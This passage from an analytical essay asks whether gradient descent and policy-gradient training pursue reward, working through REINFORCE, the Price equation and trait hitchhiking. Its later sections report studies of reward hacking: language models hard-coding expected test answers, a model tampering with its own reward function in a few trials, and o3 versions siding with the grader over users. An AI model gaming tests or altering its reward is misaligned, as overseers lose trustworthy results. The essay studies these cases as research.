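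Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition of selection requires copying, and nothing copies the strands, even when they do compete. A looser definition, proposed by the biologist Ford Doolittle and discussed in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, lets natural selection act on things that never reproduce, provided some survive longer than others. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". It still needs a population from which some members disappear, but strand B stays in the model and keeps supplying its 5%.

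The definition can be even looser. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, apply the idea to growing crystals and to gravel on a road, which collects at the edges because passing tyres don't disturb it there. Parameters that stop moving where the loss is flat would probably qualify too. But then calling training selective means little more than that it settles somewhere. Cziko admits a related problem, that Campbell's claim about knowledge can be stated so that it is true by definition.

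So gradient descent doesn't select among whole models, at least within a single run. Parts of a model sometimes undergo something close to selection, and *Optimisation* is right that gradient descent, like evolution, works without foresight.

### Do directed changes bring it closer to pursuit?

Kronfeldner describes a scale of "coupling", which measures how much the factors that determine whether a variant survives also influence which variants appear. Biological mutation is at zero. The theory of the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, in which useful features arise directly and selection is unnecessary, is at 100%. Gradient descent is near the Lamarckian end because the loss that measures success also determines each change, so it can usually work without rejecting any changes.

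*From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, also by Cziko, describes how biologists repeatedly proposed "instructive" theories, in which the environment shapes an organism directly, and later replaced them with selective ones. For example, they thought that bacteria became resistant to antibacterial agents by adapting to them, until Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that selection was responsible. The instructive account is correct for gradient descent, because people designed the procedure to work that way.

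At first sight, this makes training look more purposeful than evolution, and more like the person on the beach, who searches where small stones are likely to be. Critics of Campbell made the same point about scientists, who are more likely to come up with useful ideas because they think those ideas may solve the problem.

Simonton turns this into a formula for how "sighted" an idea is, s = p × u × v, where p is the probability of coming up with the idea at once, u is how useful it proves, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A lucky guess may have a high p and u, but it isn't sighted, because v is zero.

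A good gradient step would also score high on p and u, so the doubtful part is v. The slope does provide a rough forecast of how much the loss will fall. Multiplying the slope of −6 by the planned change of 0.6 predicts a fall of 3.6, and the actual fall is 3.24. With a learning rate of 1.1, the same calculation predicts a fall of 39.6 from a loss of 9, which is impossible because a squared error can't go below zero. A person who had made that forecast would stop and check it. The update rule takes the step anyway, because it uses the slope only to set the change and never calculates how much the loss should fall.

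Some processes also make directed changes without pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. Skin darkens in strong sunlight, which gives some protection against further exposure, but few people would say that skin is trying to avoid sunburn. Bickhard and Campbell argue that when guidance leads a process towards a good fit, the guidance comes from either luck or earlier selection. The skin's response fits their account well, since natural selection favoured it over many generations.

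In gradient descent, the guidance comes from people, who chose what the loss measures and made the program subtract the slope instead of adding it. If the program added the slope, it would raise the loss just as systematically, and only the developers would have any reason to stop it.

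## Does a policy-gradient update aim at higher reward?

When developers train a model to recognise cats, they have a formula for the loss, so the program can calculate the slope of the loss for every parameter. In reinforcement learning, developers usually have no formula for the reward. The program can score an action that the policy took, but not the ones it could have taken. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy from such scores alone, and people often have these methods in mind when they say that reinforcement learning "seeks" reward. Williams (1992) described and analysed one of the simplest, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

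### One update, step by step

Suppose a policy chooses between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 4 and the right gives 2, but the policy presses left only 25% of the time. The probability of pressing left is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is the policy's only parameter, so raising w makes left more likely.

First the program samples an action, which means drawing one at random with the policy's current probabilities. It observes the reward r and then changes the parameter by

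Δw = α · (r − b) · ∂ log π(a)/∂w.

Here α is the learning rate and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The baseline b is a number the program subtracts from every reward, often an average of recent rewards. The last factor gives the direction to move w to make the sampled action more likely. It equals 1 − p after pressing the left button and −p after pressing the right, which here are 0.75 and −0.25.

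With no baseline, and before scaling by the learning rate, a left press changes w by 4 × 0.75 = 3 and a right press changes it by 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5. Left presses happen a quarter of the time, so the average change is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

This is exactly the slope of the expected reward, the average reward the policy would earn over many presses. That it comes out right is no accident. Averaging over the actions multiplies each one's contribution by π(a), while the slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a). The two cancel, leaving

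Σ r(a) · ∂π(a)/∂w = ∂/∂w Σ π(a) · r(a),

and the sum on the right is the expected reward. The baseline adds nothing to the average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and any change that raises some of them lowers others by the same total. Williams proved this for networks with any number of parameters.

Adding 10 to both rewards therefore makes no difference to the average update either, since it amounts to using a baseline of −10.

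| Rewards for left and right | Baseline | Change after a left press | Change after a right press | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 | +3 | −0.5 | +0.375 |
| 14 and 12 | 0 | +10.5 | −3 | +0.375 |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.375 |

This holds when each attempt consists of one action. If a robot collects a reward at every step and can choose when to stop, adding 10 to each reward makes long attempts score higher than short ones, and the policy may learn to delay stopping.

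Reward can still measure how good an outcome is even if adding 10 to every reward has no effect. Preferences are also unaffected by such a shift. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will still choose tea if both come with a £10 note.

### What happens in a single run

Single updates differ widely between the rows of the table, which the average does not show. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the first press is on the right. With rewards of 14 and 12 and no baseline, the probability of pressing right rises from 75% to about 80%, although right is the worse button. With rewards of 4 and 2 and a baseline of 3, the same press lowers that probability to 74.5%.

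Williams explains that if all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the parameter takes a kind of random walk that leans towards the better action, and the policy has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. A policy that nearly always presses the right button gets nearly all its data from that button, and each press makes it a little more likely to press that button again. A baseline between the two rewards prevents this, because a press on either button then moves the policy towards the better one. So although the average update always points towards higher expected reward, a particular run isn't guaranteed to reach the highest expected reward.

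The left button's reward enters the calculation only when the policy presses left. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) notes that only what the policy samples gets a direct signal. Pressing right can still make left more likely, as in the last row of the table, but it would do the same if left gave no reward. If the baseline is an average of the rewards the policy has received so far, a policy that has only ever pressed right will have a baseline of 2, so r − b will be zero and w won't change.

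One sign of whether a process pursues a goal is how it responds when its circumstances change. Suppose that pressing left gives a reward of 1 and pressing right gives 0, and that after long training without a baseline the policy presses left 99.9% of the time. If somebody then swaps the rewards, each left press produces an update of zero, so the policy keeps pressing left, about a thousand times on average, until it happens to press right. A person who wanted the reward would try the other button much sooner. Keeping the old average reward of 1 as a baseline would help only a little, because the last factor in the update is just 0.001 after a left press. The process does eventually adapt, so it still meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which depends on whether a different policy would result, not on how quickly.

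REINFORCE also meets another criterion for agency, an inner state that represents the goal, less well than ordinary gradient descent does. The code that trains an image classifier contains the loss as a formula. But Williams stresses that REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward without estimating that gradient or storing the information needed to estimate it. The expected reward appears in the proof but not in the program, which uses only the reward it has just received. A baseline may store an average of past rewards, but replacing it with any fixed number would leave the average update unchanged.

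The rule only makes a pick more likely if it scored well and less likely if it scored badly, but the result can sometimes look like a sensible search. Suppose a policy picks numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If 11 scores better than recent picks, the update moves the mean up and narrows the curve. If 14 scores better, the update moves the mean up and widens the curve. It also widens the curve if 11 scores worse. A person might likewise search more widely when nearby options score badly. But Williams found in simulations that, with no baseline and rewards that are never negative, the curve may shrink to a point before its mean has reached any local maximum of the reward.

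### Probabilities as shares of a population

Unlike gradient descent on a fixed set of pictures, a policy-gradient method does try things, and the actions that earn more become more common, which is much closer to natural selection. The replicator equation makes the comparison exact for one learning rule. If we read an action's probability as its share of a population and its reward as its payoff, the equation says that

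rate of change of π(a) = π(a) · (r(a) − average reward).

If one action has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and the other has a probability of 0.99 and a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.01, so the first action's probability grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that a 1950s psychological model of learning becomes the replicator equation as its steps become very small. In the rule given by Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, after an action yields a payoff u between 0 and 1, the learner raises that action's probability π by αu(1 − π) and lowers every other action's probability by αu times its current value. In the example, the learner takes the first action 1% of the time, each time raising its probability by 0.99α. The rest of the time the payoff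 is zero and nothing changes. On average the probability rises by 0.0099α, which matches the replicator equation.

The rule matches the replicator equation only over a fixed length of time. With two actions, the rule is one of those that Williams classes as REINFORCE algorithms, and when both actions sometimes give reward, a run can settle permanently on the worse one, just as a small population can lose a useful gene by chance. The replicator equation never settles on the worse action if both actions start with nonzero probability, so the two eventually diverge.

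Most policies in use follow a different equation. They have one adjustable number for each action, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action's logit. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the replicator equation results if each logit grows at a rate equal to the action's reward. Ordinary gradient ascent multiplies the growth of each logit by the action's current probability as well. For two actions, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive the average rate as

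2x²(1 − x)² · (difference in reward),

where x is the probability of the first action. At x = 0.01 this gives about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the replicator rate. A rare action is at a double disadvantage, because the policy seldom samples it and because, when its logit does rise, its probability hardly changes.

The gap widens as the better action becomes rarer. The times below come from solving the two equations with a learning rate of 1.

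| Starting probability of the better action | Replicator rate | Ordinary rate | Time to reach 50%, replicator | Time to reach 50%, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never | never |

The last row shows the limit of both rules. Both multiply by the action's current probability, so neither can introduce an action that the policy would never take, however high its reward. A softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, but the policy is unlikely to try an action with a probability of one in a billion even once during training.

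*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) contrasts this with training a model to imitate supplied correct answers, where the update isn't multiplied by the model's probability for the answer. If that probability is 1%, imitation gives the answer's logit a push of 0.99, while REINFORCE gives it an average push of 0.0099.

Multiplying by the current probability can also make an update favor one method over another that earns the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 60% of the time, by another 30% of the time, and gets it wrong 10% of the time. Both methods earn 1 and mistakes earn 0. Under the replicator equation, both methods grow in proportion, so the first stays twice as likely as the second. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the first method's logit rises at a rate of 0.06 and the second's at 0.03, so the first becomes more than twice as likely as the second.

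Ahmadi and colleagues describe a similar effect in diffusion language models, which write a text by filling in blanks over many steps. Several sequences of steps can lead to the same answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. A sequence that the model samples slightly more often early in training gets more positive updates, so the model samples it even more often. They call this "trajectory locking" and describe it as a tendency of sampled training that they haven't proved must occur. If the aim were only higher reward, there would be no reason to abandon another sequence that earns the same reward.

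### When the other policies learn too

Williams's theorem assumes that rewards depend on actions in the same way while the policy changes. That assumption fails when the environment includes other policies that are also learning. Russell and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma like the one between animals. If two cooperators again get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but a defector gets 4 against a cooperator, then defecting gets 1 more whatever the partner does. Each policy's average update therefore makes it defect more often. They prove that if partners change after every round, or never change, the average dynamics take the whole population to pure defection. If all the policies began by nearly always cooperating, each one's reward would fall from about 3 to 1, even though every average update followed the slope of that policy's own expected reward.

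In another version, two partners stay together only if both have just cooperated. The update rule is the same, but the population now becomes more cooperative, as long as its members initially differ enough in how often they cooperate. Cooperating still lowers a policy's reward by 1 in the current round, but it makes the policy more likely to keep a cooperative partner. The rule's effect on everyone's reward therefore depends on who plays with whom, as it did for natural selection.

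A REINFORCE update raises expected reward on average if the steps are small and the environment stays the same. This result doesn't cover some other reinforcement-learning updates, which aren't the gradient of any objective. Even for REINFORCE, people disagree about whether raising expected reward makes reward a goal.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner also argues that two common beliefs about reward are mistaken. One is that a policy trained with rewards will come to want reward above all. The other is that a reward function describes what is good, so that a higher number means a better outcome.

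Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations of the word "reward". If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as a habit of picking up things that look like trash. The robot may later work out that the button changes its habits, but that gives it no reason to grab the button, because the presses have strengthened its habits of collecting trash and not any habit of trying to get the button pressed.

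*Models Don't "Get Reward"* similarly concludes that reward selects parameters and isn't an incentive, since the model never receives it. A commenter warned that "selects" can also mislead, because it suggests a choice among all the policies that would score well, whereas training reaches only those that a series of small changes leads to. If two policies score equally well, but slightly clumsier versions of one fail badly, training is less likely to arrive at that one.

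These arguments are mainly about the trained policy. A policy may not pursue reward even though the rule that changes it follows the gradient of expected reward. In a comment on the essay, the machine-learning researcher Paul Christiano wrote that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward, with updates based on an estimate of the reward's gradient. Turner agreed that this describes basic policy-gradient methods, but not DQN, which trains a model to predict how much reward each action will lead to.

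Turner's second claim does bear on the rule. The best support for it is reward shaping, in which developers give extra rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Someone might reward a robot for moving towards the trash without thinking that this is good in itself, so a reward function needn't describe what the developers value. But the extra rewards are part of the total whose average the update raises, so reward shaping doesn't show that the update follows something other than reward.

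Christiano also argued that the rule's direction affects which goals the policy ends up with. A policy that chooses actions for their predicted reward will tend to earn more than one that just tries to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour it over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that the difference would keep mattering because, when people score the answers, a model can almost always do slightly better by predicting which answer will score highest.

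The reply to this is that policies don't try everything. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the best policy usually assume that it samples every option often enough. Turner says that if these guarantees applied to people, anyone would end up travelling across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The researcher Steve Byrnes added that thorough exploration would include dropping an anvil on one's own head. A policy that has come to favour completing tasks may therefore avoid the experiences that would have taught it to favour reward. Christiano thought this could work only if completing the task and earning reward matched perfectly during training. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that a close match early on might be enough if the policy then becomes capable enough to avoid the cases where the two differ.

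Applied to the update rule, the argument about exploration is the same as the calculation with rare actions. Someone seeking reward who heard of a better option would try it, but REINFORCE can't reinforce that option until the policy samples it. If the policy has learned to avoid the option, the rule does nothing to make the policy try it.

Other kinds of system may be better at pursuing reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, and Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by predicting its future rewards, would maximize reward. In the comments, Turner suggested that an agent might refuse a highly rewarding blueberry because it foresaw that eating the blueberry would change its values. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to foresee the effects of its own updates would also foresee the reward, and would eat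 the blueberry. Policy-gradient training can also produce a policy that itself learns from rewards, if the developers give it a record of past rewards as input. Such a policy might detect within a few presses that the buttons had been swapped, even though REINFORCE, which trained it, would have needed about a thousand.

Critics later pointed to language models as an apparent counterexample, because many of them "hack" their rewards, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of solving the problem. Turner replied that people use "reward hacking" to mean both finding an unintended way to pass the tests and trying to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. The 2022 essay was about the second meaning, and Turner considered the critics' examples to be cases of the first. In one Anthropic experiment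 designed to lead a model towards tampering, the model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also conceded that models might come to seek reward more easily than the essay had assumed. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that the updates can strengthen. It is also hard to tell a model's motive from its behaviour alone, because a model that seeks to pass the tests and one that seeks reward may write the same program.

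REINFORCE strengthens the hard-coded answers in the same way whatever led the model to write them. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimization with Hubinger and colleagues, asked Turner what the difference was between calling reward an objective that affects behaviour only by strengthening what the model already does, and saying that reward isn't an objective and affects behaviour only in that way. For the update rule there seems to be no difference, because people holding either view would write the same program and expect the same changes to the parameters. The developers differ from the update rule because they may want more reward, and they can start another run if one settles on the worse button.

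## When training spreads a trait, what was selected for?

A policy-gradient update makes a rewarded action more likely as a whole, including the features that had nothing to do with the reward. If a model's correct answers happen to be its long ones, rewarding correct answers will probably make its answers longer. People may then disagree about whether training "wanted" long answers or correct ones. The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" helps here.

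### Small balls and black balls

The blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes Sober's example of his son's toy, a closed cylinder with a stack of discs inside. The top disc has large holes and each disc below has smaller ones, so shaking the cylinder sorts balls by size and sends the smallest to the bottom. Balls of the same size are also the same colour, and the smallest are black. After a shake, the toy has selected the small balls, and it has also selected the black ones, since they are the same balls. But it selects *for* small balls only, because they get through the holes by being small.

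Sober (2008) draws this distinction for biology in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. Selection *of* a trait occurs when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. Selection *for* a trait occurs when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. Changing one feature at a time shows the difference. A small ball painted pink would still reach the bottom, and a large ball painted black would still get stuck.

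The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that a mindless process could make this distinction. A person who picks out the small balls can have only their size in mind, even if every small ball is black, but natural selection has no mind. Fodor's *Against Darwinism* blames a tension between Darwinism and "intensional" theories, in which replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true statement false. As Sober retells the argument, a statement about selection for a trait can be true only if a mind does the selecting or if there are laws about which traits are fitter. There is no such mind, and Fodor thought there were no such laws, since being big helps some animals and being small helps others. He and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made the case in a 2010 book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, which baffled nearly all its reviewers, according to Philosophy Now (2010).

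Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and causes don't need a mind. Fodor himself accepted that a similar toy, with round holes and marbles that are both round and red, sorts for shape and not for colour. He accepted this because of how the toy works, since a green round marble would also have gone through. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature can't settle the matter in the same way. *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, similarly argues that reproductive success can favour just one of two linked traits without a breeder, just as a breeder can deliberately select one and ignore the other.

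This seems a good answer to the claim that selection for a trait needs a mind, but it doesn't always pick out a single trait. Fodor also asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. If the snow melted, white fur would stop helping, which suggests that they were selected for matching. But on snow the bears match their surroundings by being white, so their whiteness is a cause of their success too. Some philosophers have used Sober's distinction to settle similar questions about animal minds, such as whether a frog that snaps at flies is detecting flies or small dark moving things. Goode and Griffiths objected to this use because selection can be described at several levels, and the descriptions needn't exclude one another. Artiga (2011) discusses their objection in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*.

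### Red doors and coins

The same difficulty comes up in training. In their paper on learned optimization, Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a policy to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Afterwards the policy might head for doors or for anything red.

Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 whenever the policy reaches a door, and every door in training is red. The program would give the same reward for a blue door and nothing for a red window. So reaching a door causes the reward, and reaching something red only coincides with it. By Sober's definitions, there is selection for reaching doors and selection of reaching red things, and no mind has to decide between them.

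The policy need not have learned to head for doors. The program scores where the policy ends up, and the policy needs some way of getting there. If a red detector steers it, that detector helped cause the reward in every training maze, just as white fur helps hide a bear. Heading for red was therefore selected for relative to wandering about, but neither for nor against relative to heading for doors, because those two habits scored the same in every maze.

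When two habits earn the same reward, which one the policy acquires depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn or which was more common at the start.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a real case of this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained policy often ran past it to the end. Only the coin had given a reward, but running right had always been a way to reach it. Putting the coin in random places in some training levels made policies more likely to go for the coin itself, because the two habits then earned different rewards.

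Brown and Young (2026) have since studied the problem more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features are a leading influence on how behaviour carries over. If a bright red door were such a feature, a developer who wanted the policy to find doors could notice that they were all red and paint some of them blue, whereas the update rule only adjusts the policy using the mazes it is given.

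### The Price equation for one training step

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that measures how much a trait spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models that undergo reinforcement learning after their initial training on text.

Give every pair of a question and an answer a trait score s. For example, s could be 1 if the answer copies a hint in the question and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be the probability of a pair before a training step and P′ its probability afterwards. The ratio ω = P′/P shows how much more common the pair has become. The trait level T is the average of s over all pairs. Writing E for an average under the old probabilities, and Δs for any change in a pair's own score, the change in the trait level is

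ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s].

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1, and E[s] is the same as E[ω]E[s]. Substituting this gives

ΔT = (E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s]) + E[ωΔs] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when pairs with the trait grow more than pairs without it. The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the pairs themselves. In biology, this would include differences between offspring and their parents. The transmission term is zero for any trait that is visible in the answer, because an answer that copies a hint does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait inside the model, because the model may come to represent the same concept in another way, and a fixed measurement of that concept can then give a new value for an old answer.

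Suppose a model answers four-option questions by copying a hint 20% of the time and guessing at random otherwise. If the hints are right half the time, the average reward is 0.5 for copying, 0.25 for guessing, and 0.3 overall. Suppose also that each habit's ω is 1 plus its average reward minus the overall average, which is one step of the replicator equation. Then ω is 1.2 for copying and 0.95 for guessing. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04, so copying rises from 20% to 24%.

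| How often hints are right | Average reward, all answers | ω for copying | Copying after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 17.6% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.38 | 1.52 | 30.4% |

In this example, copying spreads only if it does better than guessing. A habit that often earns reward can still become rarer if the alternatives earn more. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result for whole problem-solving methods: a correct method that works only in a narrow field can become rarer as easier, more general methods spread.

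Soubki and colleagues derive the equation from evolutionary biology without using reward. It would hold just as well if the model had learned by imitation, or if somebody had changed its parameters at random. Its appearance in their derivation, which they call surprising, therefore can't be evidence that training works like natural selection.

### Tests on a table and on language models

Soubki and colleagues call it "trait hitchhiking" when selection makes a trait more or less common even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target it. They first tested the idea on a policy that was a table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every prompt-action pair had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn a reward. The researchers gave some pairs a trait that had no effect on the reward, and varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality.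 They then trained the policy for 2,000 updates with GRPO, which scores each sampled action against others for the same prompt.

The trait spread when it was correlated with high quality and became rarer when it was correlated with low quality, although the rewards were the same in every version. The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly, as it must, because it is an identity and the program could calculate every probability. The test adds a clear example of a trait spreading without contributing to the reward.

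A language model has too many possible answers for this calculation, so the researchers estimated the covariance from samples. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6, and rewarded only correct answers. In five versions of the experiment, each question came with a hint, for instance that another person had suggested D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. Another version had no hints. The researchers did three runs of every version, each with 100 updates.

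To test whether the models had learned to follow hints, the researchers used 512 further questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or absent from training, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end. This fits the invented example, in which copying beats random guessing only if hints are right more than a quarter of the time. Across all versions, the final estimate from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change on average.

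Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while they trained it on arithmetic word problems. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Features that went with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, those that went with wrong answers became weaker, and neutral ones changed little. Most of this happened in the first three to five of 20 updates, though the model's answers kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. To keep the transmission term at zero, the researchers trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which they admit may be impractical in ordinary training.

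In Sober's terms, the table shows selection of a trait but not selection for it, because the researchers made sure that the trait had no effect on reward. In the hint experiment, copying was selected for, even though the reward function doesn't mention hints. If a model can't yet do the sum, making it copy a hint that is right half the time will raise its reward, because it will get more answers right. The covariance is positive in both cases. It measures selection of a trait, and we need an experiment or knowledge of the mechanism to find out whether there was also selection for it.

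Soubki and colleagues' own example from biology shows how easily a trait that causes fitness can be confused with one that only accompanies it. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long. The biologist Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails by gluing on feathers from others, and the males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. That looks like evidence of selection for long tails, through the females' choices, but Soubki and colleagues present the long tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it.

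### Which strategies does varied training favour?

We can apply the Price equation only after a training step, because calculating ω requires the model that step produces. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as accounting rather than forecasting. Forecasting would require a theory of why some answers gain more than others.

If Fodor's argument is right, no general theory of this kind is possible. He compared being selected for with getting rich. People get rich through inheritance, greed, luck, highway robbery and much else, so he thought there was little to say about getting rich in general. Sober replied that physics has separate laws for gravity and electrical forces, but also one law, F = ma, for what any force does to an object. Evolutionary theory likewise has separate models of what causes selection in particular circumstances, and general models of its effects. On this view,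 the Price equation is a general model of effects, like F = ma, and training still lacks models of what causes selection in particular circumstances.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij and others with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common, so that people can test claims they have mostly just argued about. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that.

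An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In it, a policy can approach each task either by reasoning about how the task will be graded or by using a skill specific to that task. The more successful approach becomes more common, much as in the replicator equation, and both improve with practice. What the policy learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

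Training in varied environments could give a general strategy more practice than any one local skill. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, using a local skill in half of them and a general strategy in the other half. If all the attempts are in one environment, the skill and the strategy each get 500 rounds of practice. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments and local skills don't carry over at all, each local skill gets five rounds, while a general strategy that carries over completely still gets 500.

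In the essay's simulations, reasoning about reward could win even if it was rare at first, as long as there were enough different environments. This assumed that such reasoning gave better results on average to begin with and carried over at least as well as the local skills. By the essay's own account, some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. So even if varied training favours general strategies, it may not favour reasoning about reward in particular.

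Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises a problem much like that of the red doors. It describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that could all be as fit as possible in training, and says there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the rest. If several of these motivations lead to the same rewarded behaviour, the reward can't favour one over another.

Experiments on real models have given mixed results. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader liked one thing and its users or developers liked another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a similar experiment on the open model Olmo 3 that did not find the effect. Both experiments compared earlier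 and later stages of training, so neither directly tested whether variety makes the difference.

### Is there anything left for "aim" to explain?

None of these equations has a term for an aim, but that proves little by itself, because the Price equation holds just as well when somebody has one. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations, as Soubki and colleagues recount, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. The equation can account for the ears in the same way as for the tameness, so we couldn't tell from it which of them Belyaev wanted.

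His aim explains other things, such as why he tested for tameness. It also helps predict what he would have done if the test had gone wrong. If some foxes had passed only because they were too sleepy to bite, he would presumably have changed the test.

It is hard to see what the word "aimed" adds to an account of a single training step. Anyone who knows the model, the sampled answers, their rewards and the update rule can calculate the new probabilities, and adding that training "aimed" at correct answers doesn't change the result. The word may still be a useful shortcut for people who can't do the calculation.

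In the hint experiment, the reward function made no errors, since it rewarded only correct answers. The update rule still strengthened copying when copying led to reward, and had no step for checking whether the model was learning arithmetic. A developer who wanted the model to learn arithmetic would have a reason to change the hints. Soubki and colleagues suggest a different remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait, but someone first has to decide that the trait is unwanted.

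## Is the stated loss what training actually minimizes?

Training often does things that the written loss doesn't specify, and sometimes it moves the parameters in a way that no loss could describe. The loss is still the obvious candidate for training's goal, if it has one, because developers write it down and the program uses its slope at every step.

### What a finite step does

Because gradient descent takes steps of a certain length, it drifts off the smooth path of steepest descent between one calculation of the slope and the next. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated where it drifts to. For moderate step sizes, it stays closer to the smooth path on a slightly different loss,

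L + (h/4) · |∇L|²,

where L is the written loss, h is the learning rate and |∇L|² is the sum of the squared slopes. The extra term is large where the loss is steep, so it acts as a penalty on steepness that nobody put in the program.

This is easy to check with the loss L = w²/2, whose slope is w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Smooth descent on L for the same length of time multiplies w by e^(−0.1), or 0.905. On the modified loss, the slope is 1.05w, and smooth descent multiplies w by e^(−0.105), or 0.900. If we halve the learning rate, the one-step gap between gradient descent and smooth descent on L shrinks to about a quarter, while the gap between gradient descent and smooth descent on the modified loss shrinks to about an eighth, in line with Barrett and Dherin's theorem.

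In this example the extra term affects only the speed, because both losses are lowest at w = 0. The extra term matters more when many parameter settings are equally good. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, the input is 1, and the right answer is 1. Any pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. The runs below all start from a = 2 and b = 0.

| Learning rate | Final a and b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
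| Extremely small | 2.06 and 0.49 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 2.02 and 0.50 | 4.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.83 and 0.55 | 3.65 |

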